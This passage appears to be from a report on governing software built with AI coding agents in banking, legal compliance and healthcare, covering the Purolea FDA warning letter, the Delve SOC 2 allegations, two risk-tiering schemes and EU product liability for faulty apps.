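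The opposing argument is that these controls assume that code changes slowly and has known authors. Yadav (2026) warns in *AI-assisted code creates new kinds of risk for payment infrastructure* that developers can now rewrite payment code faster than anyone can check its reliability. Suppose a bank's reviewers spend half an hour on each of 40 changes a week, or 20 hours in total. If agents raise the number to 400, equally careful review takes 200 hours, the work of five full-time people. The bank can hire more reviewers, slow the agents down or accept less careful reviews. Kang cites an analysis in which reviews took 91% longer with AI coding tools.

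Supervisors are adding to the pressure for speed. Pape (2026) reports in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* that the ECB wants banks to fix technical weaknesses faster because AI has shortened the time they have to respond. Faster fixes make sense for security, but Knight's failure began with a seemingly rushed step that a second person could have checked in minutes. Banks could automate such checks, since a program can easily confirm that eight servers hold the same software version.

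The assumption that the author of code understands it is harder to fix. FINRA requires people who are primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing a share-trading algorithm to register as securities traders, which involves passing an exam. A trader who describes a strategy to an AI agent would presumably count as the algorithm's designer, and so could be held responsible for it, but may be unable to explain what the code does. Having different people request, build and approve a change is also less useful if the approver relies on the agent's summary of it.

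The best-documented losses from faulty financial software came before coding agents, and the known problems with AI-built tools in finance mostly involve exposed data. This is weak evidence that the controls work, because banks seldom disclose internal errors or how they wrote the code involved. Large banks already have most of the controls they need for AI-built software, provided they pay for enough reviewers and find the tools their employees build. That argument is much less convincing for the two founders, because their safeguards depend on how carefully their partner bank checks. Evolve had known about its shortfall for at least seven months before customers lost access to their money.

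## AI-built tools for legal work and compliance

Legal and compliance software mostly produces documents that other people rely on without repeating the work behind them. A court relies on a filing, an inspector on a written procedure, and a bank on a supplier's security report. A faulty ledger will not match the bank's records, but a procedure that leaves out a legal requirement may read as smoothly as a complete one, so nobody notices until an inspector visits or something goes wrong.

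Suppose a lawyer has a coding agent build a calculator for appeal deadlines. In most US federal civil cases, the losing side has 30 days from the judgment to appeal, but the agent adds one calendar month instead. The lawyer tests it with a judgment dated 15 June and gets 15 July, which is correct because June has 30 days. For a judgment on 15 March, the calculator shows 15 April, a day after the real deadline. The calculator displays no error, so the lawyer may file late and the client may lose the right to appeal.

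### Advice, filings and evidence of compliance

How soon an error comes to light depends partly on what the tool produces and who uses the result.

| What the tool does | Example | Who relies on it | How an error may come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises on the law | An app that tells tenants whether an eviction notice is valid | The tenant | The tenant loses in court |
| Fills in filings | A website that turns a debtor's answers into a bankruptcy petition | The debtor, the creditors and the court | A creditor or the court objects |
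| Produces evidence of compliance | A program that checks a company's security settings and writes a report | The company's customers | Someone steals the customers' data |

Filings get the most outside checking because the office that receives them can reject them. The US tax authority also requires developers of electronic filing software to pass a set of test returns before it accepts real ones. These tests can catch a wrong sum or a missing field, but not a deduction that the taxpayer failed to claim.

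Tools that produce evidence of compliance are the most worrying category. The company that pays for a compliance report wants a good result, and the customers who read it usually can't inspect the systems it describes. By contrast, a tenant who gets bad legal advice has a personal reason to question it.

The best-known cases in this field involve AI products or AI-written documents, and none depended on who wrote a program's code. They are still relevant because the same duties apply to a tool that a coding agent built.

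### Rules for tools that give legal help

US states allow only licensed lawyers to practise law, which generally includes applying the law to a particular person's situation. Selling a blank form with general instructions is usually allowed. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that a website's makers had practised law in California without a licence. The website's software prepared bankruptcy petitions, chose which property the debtor should claim as protected from creditors, and cited the law for each choice. Someone could now use an AI agent to build a similar website in days, and might not know about the ruling.

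Limits on providing legal advice and services without a licence vary widely. Texas exempts software clearly labelled as no substitute for a lawyer's advice. England and Wales reserve only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised practitioners and let anyone give general legal advice. Even a licensed lawyer can break these rules by publishing an app that advises people in states where the lawyer has no licence.

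Defenders of limits on unlicensed legal advice argue that most people can't tell good advice from bad. Critics reply that the usual alternative is no advice. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Both arguments have force, but licensing is a poor way to judge software because it concerns who provides the advice and doesn't test whether the advice is right. A housing charity's tool may be illegal even if it is built more carefully than one a local lawyer can legally offer.

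Consumer protection law applies to what sellers claim, whether or not they are lawyers. DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had employed no lawyers to check its legal features. DoNotPay also advertised a feature that would check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address, which the FTC alleged didn't work. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers under an order that the FTC finalised in early 2025. The order also bars the company from claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer.

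That order is a useful warning to anyone selling an AI-built compliance checker, because a claim that the tool finds violations must be backed by testing. But the FTC acted years after the service went on sale, and it addressed the advertising without setting a standard for legal software. This kind of case therefore poses little risk to sellers who make only modest claims.

Lawyers also have professional duties when they use such tools. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, they must supervise the non-lawyers who help them. In 2024 the association advised that this duty extends to generative AI, and that the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task. A lawyer who signs a federal court filing also certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into it. The lawyer with the deadline calculator therefore can't blame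 the agent, and should have checked the calculator against the court's rules or counted the days by hand. These duties are the strongest protection for legal work, but they apply only to lawyers. A start-up's operations manager who builds a tool to track privacy obligations has no equivalent professional duty.

### The Purolea warning letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes, in Livonia, Michigan. The FDA inspected it in October 2025 and sent its owner a warning letter on 2 April 2026. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes this as the first time the FDA cited a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet its manufacturing duties.

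According to FDA's letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the firm told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents wrote drug specifications, procedures, and the master records that tell staff how to make each batch. The firm did not properly review these documents.

Purolea had also distributed its drugs without collecting evidence that its manufacturing process reliably produced drugs of the required quality, a step called process validation. When the investigators pointed this out, the firm said it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

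The FDA cited two long-standing rules, neither of which mentions AI:

- Section 211.22(c) of the federal drug manufacturing regulations makes a firm's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. The FDA said Purolea broke this rule by failing to check that the AI-written documents were accurate and met its manufacturing requirements.
- Section 211.100 requires procedures for controlling production. The FDA cited it for the missing process validation.

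If Purolea starts making drugs again, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces or recommends for these duties. This does not ban the use of AI, and a lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the action did not mean the agency was against AI.

The case is weaker evidence about AI than the headlines suggest, because Purolea had other serious failings and might well have skipped process validation even without an AI agent. The FDA found insects, filth and leaves in the building. Purolea released finished drugs without testing them for microbes, and it did not adequately test ingredients at high risk of a type of contamination that has killed people elsewhere. It also relied on its suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable.

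The case also concerned documents rather than software, so it isn't evidence of how often AI-written software fails. The FDA did not identify a specific error in any of the AI-written documents, publish the agent's name, or describe what the firm had asked the agent to do. Purolea has stopped production, so nobody has tested whether the same documents would have been acceptable after a proper review.

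The case clearly shows that "the AI never told us" is no defence. It also points to a weakness in human review. A reviewer who doesn't know that the law requires process validation can read every AI-written page carefully and not notice that it is missing. The reviewer needs a separate list of duties, taken from the regulations or from someone who knows them. The FDA's advice that Purolea hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation addresses this better than its demand for sign-off.

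Software can make such an omission harder to notice. If Purolea's owner had asked an agent to build a compliance dashboard from the firm's procedures, the dashboard could have shown a green tick beside every item without listing process validation at all.

### Security reports and the allegations against Delve

Many companies won't buy software from a supplier without a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's controls over customers' data. Dozens of technology vendors now sell tools that speed up this work. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026) explains that most of these vendors are not accounting firms, so they can't give the opinion. Some refer customers to networks of accounting firms, often small ones. An auditor quoted in the article complained of reports that are "all exactly the same, with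 a different client logo".

The following month, an anonymous writer accused one vendor, Delve, of far worse. Delve was founded in 2023, claimed more than 1,000 customers and was valued at $300 million. It said its AI agents could cut the work from weeks or months to days. According to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, in the business magazine Inc., the writer, who used the name DeepDelver, alleged that Delve produced fraudulent audit reports and invented evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place. The writer also alleged that overseas "certification mills" approved the reports without proper checks, and that the product used pre-filled templates and very little AI.

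Delve denied this on 20 March, saying that reports naturally overlap because most such platforms use a fixed set of controls based on accepted standards. It said its templates were only starting points, customers were responsible for finalising their own material, and they could choose their own auditor or an independent, accredited one from its network. On 3 April its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. Some people have speculated that the posts' writer has links to a competitor.

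Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, and one founder described this as parting ways. Several customers said they were leaving or hiring new auditors. One of them, Wispr Flow, reported that an internal audit had found gaps between its policies and its practices. Lovable, the vibe-coding platform, said it had already moved to another vendor in late 2025. *Greenboard raises $15.5 million to keep compliance from slowing down business* (Kubinec, 2026), a Fortune article about another compliance company, still described the matter as allegations on 12 May.

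Corporate Compliance Insights relays the claim that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, but this similarity is not decisive. Delve's explanation could account for identical descriptions of controls, since many start-ups use the same cloud services in the same way, but it accounts much less well for identical findings about whether those controls worked. The auditors' working papers would be far better evidence, because they should record what somebody tested at each company. Wispr Flow's gaps are consistent with the allegations, but honest audits also find gaps between policy and practice.

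The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has since told the people who inspect accounting firms to look for this kind of problem, though its guidance does not name Delve. Under the profession's standards, SOC 2 work is "nonconforming" if the accountant doesn't adapt it to the client's risks and so produces identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that reviewers often can't detect this by looking at one file. A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, may compare several reports, often about five, from different partners in the firm.

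A sample of five reports is enough to expose copied text but will often miss occasional fabrication. If 10% of a firm's reports rested on invented evidence, a random sample of five would miss all of them 59% of the time. Firms in the AICPA's programme are reviewed only once every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A firm that signs 1,000 reports a year would sign 3,000 between reviews.

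A bad compliance report can mislead both the company that bought it and that company's customers. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be legally exposed. Some of Delve's clients handle health data, and US health regulators do not recognise private certificates of HIPAA compliance, so holding one does not change a company's duties under HIPAA.

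### Could AI-built checks raise standards?

Regulators don't review most compliance software before it is sold, so anyone can sell a program that writes security policies or tracks legal duties without getting approval first. Medical device makers must validate the software they use in their quality systems, and banks must manage their suppliers, but those duties apply to the buyer, not the seller.

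This lack of control has an advantage, because a company that could never afford a compliance department can now run some compliance checks. For example, a two-person health start-up could have an agent build a program that checks every night whether former staff can still log in, whether the backups work, and whether the database limits which records each user can read. Nightly readings from the live system are also better evidence than screenshots from a single day when the controls were working. Vendors argue that their tools make SOC 2 reports accessible to more companies, and accountants who criticise the vendors' marketing acknowledge that automatic evidence collection is useful.

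AI-built checkers could raise standards overall even if they are mediocre. Imagine 1,000 companies with one serious security fault each. Of these, 800 have no checks, and 200 pay a consultant who finds 90% of the faults, which leaves 820. If all 1,000 switch to an AI-built checker that finds half, only 500 remain. However, among the 200 companies that used to pay a consultant, faults rise from 20 to 100, and those companies may hold the most sensitive data.

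The benefit also depends on how people use the result. A weak check can put more patients at risk if its report persuades a hospital to give patient records to a start-up it would otherwise have refused. It is therefore much safer for a company to use an AI-built checker privately to find things to fix than to show customers the result as a certificate.

Some duties are also harder to automate than others. Dave Feldman, who runs the compliance company Greenboard, told Fortune that firms are "not going to be able to vibe code" the specific requirements for financial books and records. Feldman has a commercial interest in this claim because his company sells the alternative. An AI agent can certainly build an archive, but it is harder to determine which messages the law covers and confirm that none are missing. US brokers must keep many business messages for at least three years, and an archive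 that omits one chat channel will seem to work until an investigator asks for a message from that channel.

Vendors' figures don't show whether these tools raise standards. Delve's 1,000 customers and Greenboard's 500 financial institutions show demand, and counts of reports or completed policies show only that the software produces documents. A randomised trial would be much more convincing. Researchers could recruit small companies with no compliance programme, give half of them the tool, and six months later send inspectors who don't know which companies have it. The inspectors would check the systems directly, for example by testing whether a former employee's password still works. If the tool cut the share of companies with a serious fault from 60% to 40%, a trial with about 100 companies in each group would probably detect the difference.

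The researchers should also plant known faults in test systems, including a missing legal requirement like Purolea's, and count how often the tool reports no problems.

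## How organisations can match checks to risk

A law firm can let a paralegal build a program that renames scanned files, because a mistake wastes only a few minutes. A calculator for court deadlines needs much more care, since one wrong date can make a client lose the right to appeal. Hospitals and banks also have to decide how carefully to check each tool their staff build, and they have limited expert time for checking.

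The simplest policy is to check every tool the same way. One city government's *AI Coding Governance Framework* (2026) requires the IT department to review all code before launch. That works while staff build only a few tools. If a hospital's staff build 50 tools a year and its reviewer has 100 days to check them, each tool gets two days. If 40 are harmless and the reviewer skips them, the other ten can get ten days each.

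Two schemes from the summer of 2026 try to sort tools or changes in this way: VIBE-HI, for healthcare, and Governed AI-Assisted Engineering, which uses a bank as its main example.

### VIBE-HI: the worst answer sets the tier

Alqheedan and Alzughaibi ask four questions about a proposed tool:

- Does it use patients' data?
- Does its output inform a treatment decision?
- Can the clinician check the output independently?
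- Does it affect one person or a whole institution?

The riskiest answer sets the tier, even if the other three are harmless. A tool that handles any patient data goes in Orange or above. A tool goes in Red if it directly influences treatment and clinicians may act on its output without checking it.

| Tier | Example | Who builds it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | A personal study aid | The clinician | The clinician |
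| Yellow | A teaching app for many users, with no patient data | The clinician, with peer review | The department |
| Orange | A tool that handles patient data | The clinician and engineers together | A named clinician and a named engineer |
| Red | Decision support connected to the health record | Engineers, from the clinician's requirements | The institution, which signs it off |

At Red, the engineers also follow IEC 62304, the medical device software standard.

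The scheme mainly addresses what Alqheedan and Alzughaibi call comprehension abdication, "the structural surrender of understanding to a generative system". Clinicians who have done this can't explain their own program, foresee how it will fail or change it reliably without asking the AI again. Professional programmers also depend on code they haven't read, such as libraries and compilers, but they can normally read the part they wrote themselves, whereas in vibe coding nobody has read the part the AI wrote.

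VIBE-HI therefore adds three quality measures to an existing international standard for software quality:

- **Code provenance transparency** is the completeness of the record of prompts, model versions and edits. Green tools need a log, and Red tools need a full signed audit trail.
- **Comprehension coverage** is the share of the code that its owner can explain at a review. It must be "high" for a small Green tool and 100% for a Red one, which engineers own.
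- **Hallucination resilience** is the program's ability to fail safely if the AI invented a package, an interface or a rule. Green tools need basic checks, while Red tools need full adversarial testing and formal verification.

Only one of these thresholds, the 100%, is a number, and two reviewers could easily disagree about what counts as "high". Taken literally, the second measure also rules out vibe coding in the narrow sense, even at Green, because people who haven't read their code can explain very little of it. Yet the scheme's own Green example is a protein-analysis platform that a researcher built with four prompts in under ten minutes, and the scheme calls for only a prompt log and basic security in that case.

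Alqheedan and Alzughaibi also don't clearly distinguish AI-built software from software that runs an AI model. They write that vibe-coded tools don't behave deterministically, but a finished date calculator gives the same output for the same input, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Governed AI-Assisted Engineering: sorting each change

Kang classifies each piece of work that an agent does, so two changes to the same program can get different levels of oversight. The scheme looks at four dimensions:

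- regulatory impact, which is "strategic" if the code affects a function that regulators want people to oversee, such as credit approval
- customer proximity, which is direct, indirect or internal
- reversibility, meaning whether the bank can undo the change without harming customers
- data sensitivity, which is highest for personal data

A program then applies these rules in order and stops at the first one that fits:

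1. Strategic work goes to Tier 1, the strictest.
2. Work that directly affects customers goes to Tier 2.
3. Work that indirectly affects customers goes to Tier 2 if it involves personal data or the bank can't reverse it.
4. If the program's confidence in its own classification is below a set threshold, the work goes to Tier 1.
5. Work linked to a strategic function goes to Tier 1 if the link is direct and to Tier 2 if it runs through other code.
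6. Everything else goes to Tier 3.

| Tier | What people do | Evidence about their part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve the agent's approach before it writes code, then approve the release | Who reviewed it, when and why, what they changed, and a signed release |
| 2 | Approve the release | Who approved it, and a signed release |
| 3 | Step in only if monitoring finds a problem | None; the release is automatic |

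Every tier also keeps the classification, a trace of how the agent produced the code, test results, security scans and monitoring records.

Kang sketches a proof that raising any risk dimension never lowers the level of oversight, but under the published rules it can. Suppose the program is unsure whether a change affects credit approval. If the change is to an internal tool, rule 4 sends it to Tier 1. If it is to a customer-facing app, rule 2 sends it to Tier 2 before rule 4 applies, so the riskier change gets less oversight. Moving rules 4 and 5 ahead of rule 2 would fix this.

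Kang models how much the scheme would slow work and estimates that a bank would keep between 84% and 97% of the speed of unsupervised agents, with a central estimate of 91%. The central estimate assumes that 70% of the work is in Tier 3 and runs at 98% of full speed, 20% is in Tier 2 at 85%, and 10% is in Tier 1 at 55%. Nobody measured any of these inputs at a bank using the scheme. If the shares refer to tasks of equal size, adding up the time they take gives about 88% instead, because slower tasks take up more of the total time. The same method gives 68% for a hospital with half its tasks in Tier 1, 30% in Tier 2 and 20% in Tier 3.

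Kang cites measured results, including gains of 20% to 56% on well-defined coding tasks, but those studies measured AI coding tools without this scheme. Similarly, VIBE-HI takes its figures on insecure code and overconfident builders from studies that did not test the framework.

### A ward dashboard under both schemes

Suppose a charge nurse has an agent build a dashboard that shows which beds are free. A month later, the nurse adds each patient's name and latest observations, such as pulse and blood pressure. Then a doctor asks for a triage score that ranks patients by urgency. Kang thinks the four dimensions work in any field as long as the organisation replaces the list of strategic functions, so patients are the customers in the table.

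| Version | VIBE-HI | Governed AI-Assisted Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Free beds only | Yellow | Tier 3 |
| Names and observations | Orange | Tier 2 if it indirectly affects patients; Tier 3 if the hospital calls it internal |
| Triage score | Red if staff may act on it without checking | Tier 1 if the hospital lists triage as strategic; otherwise probably Tier 2 |

The two schemes differ most on the second version. Under VIBE-HI, patient data alone is enough to require an engineer. Under the other scheme, an agent could release the same dashboard without anyone's approval if the hospital called it internal, because rule 3 covers personal data only in work that affects customers. Kang describes Tier 3 work as low-risk on every dimension, so this gap is probably an oversight.

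Both schemes can put the triage score in their strictest tier. At Red, engineers take over the code, whereas in Tier 1 the agent still writes it and a person approves the plan and the release. Suppose the agent's code treats a missing blood pressure as normal, so a patient whom nobody has checked for six hours drops to the bottom of the list. An engineer who has to explain every line has a good chance of noticing the error, but a reviewer who approves a plan to "rank patients by their latest observations" may miss it.

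VIBE-HI therefore seems safer for the ward, mainly because of its rule on patient data. The other scheme is better at detecting changes to the tool, because adding the score is a new task, which the program classifies automatically. Under VIBE-HI, the nurse has to remember to fill in the form again. Whether the score is a medical device depends on the law, not on either classification.

### Classification and drift

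Neither scheme is supported by outcome data. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi tried theirs on four cases and acknowledge that they don't know whether different assessors would reach the same tier. They propose a study of expert consensus, then a test of agreement between assessors, and eventually a comparison of safety events with and without the scheme. Kang plans to consult five to eight practitioners. Experts can agree on a scheme that doesn't work, so only the comparison of safety events would show whether patients are safer.

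Even careful builders can underestimate the risk of their own tools. Ong and colleagues propose a simpler scheme with three tiers. Tier 1 covers personal tools that use no patient data and have no bearing on clinical decisions, and the main safeguard is the builder's own testing. Tier 2 covers a team's administrative tools. For these, a second person reviews the logic and a named person maintains the tool. Tier 3 covers tools that are patient-facing, handle identifiable data or could directly influence clinical decisions. These need formal validation and a review by the institution.

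The team put their calculator for eye injections in Tier 1 because only its developer uses it and the arithmetic is simple. But the doctor uses the result to decide when the next injection is due, so it affects a clinical decision. VIBE-HI would put the calculator in Orange at least, which would mean finding an engineering partner for a tool that took less than fifteen minutes to build. The team read the code and checked the outputs, which seems about right for the risk and is more than their own Tier 1 requires.

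Alqheedan and Alzughaibi accept that their scheme will be too strict with some harmless tools, and argue that under-governing a clinical tool is worse than over-governing one. This is true of any single tool that reaches the committee. But if a truthful answer means waiting weeks for an engineer, some staff will give a false one or not submit the tool at all, in which case it gets no checks. A study of agreement between assessors wouldn't detect this, because the assessors wouldn't be rating their own projects.

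Kang relies less on what the builder says, because software can trace which systems the new code connects to. Under Kang's plan, the classifier would also run alongside human judgement before it controls anything. Kang still lists confidently stated but wrong information as one way the scheme could fail.

Tools can also become riskier without any change to the code. Suppose the second version of the dashboard lists patients by how long ago a nurse last checked them. If doctors start their rounds at the top of the list, they are using its order as a triage score, which nobody designed it to be. There is no new coding task to classify and no obvious reason to fill in a new form. VIBE-HI's register gives each tool an owner and a review date, so the next review could catch this. Kang would raise the tier as soon as a tool's scope expands, but that depends on someone noticing the expansion.

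Drift between tiers is easier to manage when builders plan for it. Ong and colleagues put the Cataract Calendar, their eyedrop schedule, in Tier 2 but expect it to move towards Tier 3 as it reaches patients. They see that move as a checkpoint and plan quality checks and an information governance review before the pilot.

Kang also lets work move down a tier after at least 20 clean releases in a row, if there are no anomalies, the rejection rate is below 5% and compliance staff approve. Twenty clean releases are weak evidence, since they rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 14%.

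### Rules that institutions have published

*Custom-Developed Applications and Generative AI Coding Tools* (Chester, 2026), by the University of Georgia's head of IT, lets departments build what they like within their own environment, but requires approval for any tool that connects to the university's core systems or serves other departments. A department can therefore build a dashboard that shows data it already has without approval, but needs approval if the dashboard has its own live connection to a core system. The department must maintain whatever it builds, even after the person who built it leaves.

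This test is easy to apply because it depends on a tool's connections, which IT staff can verify. But it doesn't account for what happens if the tool is wrong. If a hospital copied it, a triage score that ran on an exported file could avoid the technical review. The university also requires staff to get approval before they reuse official data in a new application, and that rule would help here. TCEA, a Texas association for technology in education, similarly suggests that schools first ask whether an app touches student data.

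Hospital policies more often concern AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (Underwood and Beech, 2026) covers AI systems that Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals, an English NHS trust, develops as well as those it buys. Mount Sinai's *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025) also covers both. Such wording clearly includes a product that runs an AI model, but it is less clear whether it includes an ordinary dashboard whose code an AI agent wrote. The Doncaster and Bassetlaw policy also lets staff use freely available AI tools only for non-clinical purposes and without personal data, so a nurse who asked a free chatbot to write a triage score would probably break this rule.

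According to *AI governance has to follow the work* (Josephson, 2026), the security chief at Surescripts, an American health information network, tells staff which models they may use, for what purpose and in which environment. Legal, privacy, clinical informatics and software specialists share responsibility for these rules.

These documents set out rules but do not report results. The closest thing to evidence of what happens in practice is *The 2026 benchmark for building with AI in healthcare* (2026), a survey by Paubox, which sells secure email to healthcare organisations. It covers 151 leaders at organisations that already use AI coding assistants. Of these organisations, 38% have clinical staff who build software, and 76% built at least six tools in the past year.

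*Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026), which appears to draw on the same survey, reports that leaders at nearly nine in ten of the organisations say security or compliance teams usually or always check AI-written code before release if it handles patient data. Yet 70% have found an AI-built tool handling such data without the knowledge of IT or security staff. Both can be true because reviewers see only what people submit. Only half have a written policy on coding assistants in force. Training doesn't seem to be enough either. While 93% have trained at least some staff, 93% also say that real patient data reaches the assistants at least some of the time.

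The survey can't show whether tiers work, because it had no questions about them or about whether reviewed code later caused problems. It does suggest that organisations should find the tools first. A hospital could let staff build low-risk tools without review but still ask them to register each one, which takes a minute and gives IT a list to revisit. Georgia's rule doesn't require registration for local tools, so people outside the department may not notice when one becomes important.

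Organisations also need people who can do the work that the higher tiers require. Moore (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Agentic AI are Changing Strategy for Commercial AI Adoption*, suggests that hospitals build narrow administrative tools themselves and consider buying thoroughly validated products for high-risk clinical uses. Even the in-house tools require controlled development environments, security controls and teams that can turn a prototype into a dependable system. Many hospitals may not be ready. In a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders, cited by Alqheedan and Alzughaibi, only 22% were confident they could produce a complete AI audit trail within 30 days.

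### Builders without an institution

A GP who runs a practice alone has no committee to read a VIBE-HI form and no colleague to approve a release. Both schemes assume such people exist, so they offer little to a builder without them. Even if the GP answered the four questions honestly, nobody else would be there to enforce the result.

A flat rule suits this builder better. Healthy Debate's position is that vibe-coded tools must never process personal health information. A GP can apply that rule without a committee, and it would have ruled out the exposed patient management system that Brunner described. It would not stop a dose calculator that stores nothing, so the GP needs a second rule against vibe-coded tools whose output someone might act on without checking. For anything beyond those limits, the GP can pay an engineer or buy a product.

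## Who pays when AI-built software causes harm

A patient harmed by faulty software gets compensation only if they can find someone who is legally responsible and able to pay. Liability depends mainly on who made the product, who used it, how careful they were and what they promised.

In a hypothetical case, a doctor at a private clinic has a coding agent build an app that calculates starting doses of background insulin at 0.2 units per kilogram. The doctor never reads the code, and the app runs on an outside hosting platform. Staff use it for months without trouble. Then the doctor asks the agent for a tidier screen, and the change introduces a fault that sometimes makes the app use the previous patient's weight. A colleague enters 80 kg for a new patient, but the app uses the previous patient's 160 kg and shows 32 units instead of 16. The colleague prescribes 32 units, and the patient's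 blood sugar falls low enough to cause brain damage.

### What the patient has to prove

The patient could bring four kinds of claim:

| Claim | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed the patient a duty of care and was careless, and this caused the harm |
| Professional malpractice | The clinician fell below the standard of a competent colleague, and this caused the harm |
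| Strict product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm |
| Contract | The defendant broke a promise to the patient, and this caused the loss |

In a negligence claim, the patient would argue that a reasonable builder retests an app after changing it, and that a test with two patients in a row would have exposed the fault. To prove malpractice, which is negligence by a professional, the patient usually needs testimony from an expert in the same field. The expert could say that any competent doctor can multiply 80 by 0.2 and should have noticed that 32 was double the right answer.

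Strict liability entitles a patient to be compensated for harm from a defective product without proving that the builder was careless, but the patient may have to argue that the app counts as a product. A contract claim is the least promising because the patient's only contract, if any, is with the clinic, and clinics rarely promise a particular result.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts difficult arguments about what counts as a defect in complex AI systems that adapt. But the insulin app runs no AI model, so an expert can reproduce the fault by entering the same two weights. The expert needs the faulty version to do this, and an agent may have since overwritten it.

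### The five possible defendants

**The builder** is personally liable for negligence in most legal systems, but the employer normally pays for harm an employee causes at work. If the clinic had hired a two-person company instead, the patient might have to sue that company, which may own too little to pay the damages.

**The prescriber** is often the easiest person to sue. *Explainability matters* (2025), an analysis of liability in healthcare, points out that a patient may sue the doctor or hospital even when the software was at fault, because it is hard to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The prescriber could reply that the clinic supplied the app and it had always worked. That defence would be stronger for an established commercial product than for an app a colleague built in a weekend.

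**The clinic** is legally responsible for both employees and for its own decision to let staff use an app nobody had checked. It probably also has insurance, so in practice it is the most likely to pay. A court can find fault with both the app and the prescription. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a hypothetical diagnostic product that misses a disease, and treats the error as a failure of the device, the clinician, or both.

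**The hosting platform** only ran the app as written, so the claim against it is weak. The claim would be stronger if the harm had come from something the platform controls, such as a setting that made patients' records public by default.

**The coding-agent company** has the most money. The patient would have to show that the agent was defective or the company was careless, and that the clinic's failure to test the change doesn't excuse the company. The company would reply that the agent can write almost any program, that it warned users to check the output, and that it didn't know this program would set insulin doses. The patient's best answer is that the agent introduced the error while doing what the company sells it to do. No court seems to have decided such a case yet.

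### What the EU directive covers

The EU will soon make strict liability for software much clearer. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and expressly lists software as a product. It covers products first supplied or used commercially on or after 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the EU corrected it in May to include that day.

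An app that the clinic first used in 2025 would stay under the old rules unless a later change made it riskier and altered its purpose or performance in a way its maker had not foreseen. The changed app would then count as a new product. Adding dose advice to an appointment app would probably be such a change, unlike tidying its screen.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work, data used for work, purely financial loss and breaches of privacy. It would therefore not cover the founders' faulty savings ledger or a leak like the one Brunner found, although those patients could seek compensation under data protection law.

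**Defect.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the final text, states in its recitals (explanatory passages that guide courts) that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The insulin app would therefore still be defective if it told users to "always check the dose". The maker can escape liability if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The builder's inability to read code is irrelevant to that defence, because any competent engineer could have found this fault.

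**Updates.** A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence isn't available if the defect came from software or an update under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The clinic in the invented case would therefore be liable even though the app was sound when it entered service.

**Disclosure.** If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court can also require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form. For an AI-built app, the evidence could include the code, test results, prompts and the agent's logs. The order covers only evidence the defendant has, so a clinic that never kept its prompts wouldn't breach the order, but it would have little evidence to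 defend itself with.

**Presumptions.** The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume some of this in certain situations, unless the defendant proves otherwise:

- It presumes a defect if the defendant withholds evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
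- It presumes that the defect caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

An app's use of the wrong patient's weight is close to an obvious malfunction. If the app was also a medical device and did not comply with the device rules, the patient would have a second ground for the same presumption.

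**Open-source software.** The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A doctor who posts an insulin calculator online as a hobby is therefore not liable under the directive, but a company that builds the doctor's code into a product it sells is liable for defects in that code. The exemption ends if the developer supplies the software in exchange for personal data and uses that data for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility.

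**Small software makers.** A small firm owes an injured patient the same compensation as a large one would. But if it supplies a component to a larger manufacturer, the two can agree in advance that the manufacturer won't reclaim the compensation from it. This helps a start-up that sells a dose module to a device company, but not one that sells its own app. Neither a contract nor national law can limit what an injured person may claim, so there is no cap on the amount.

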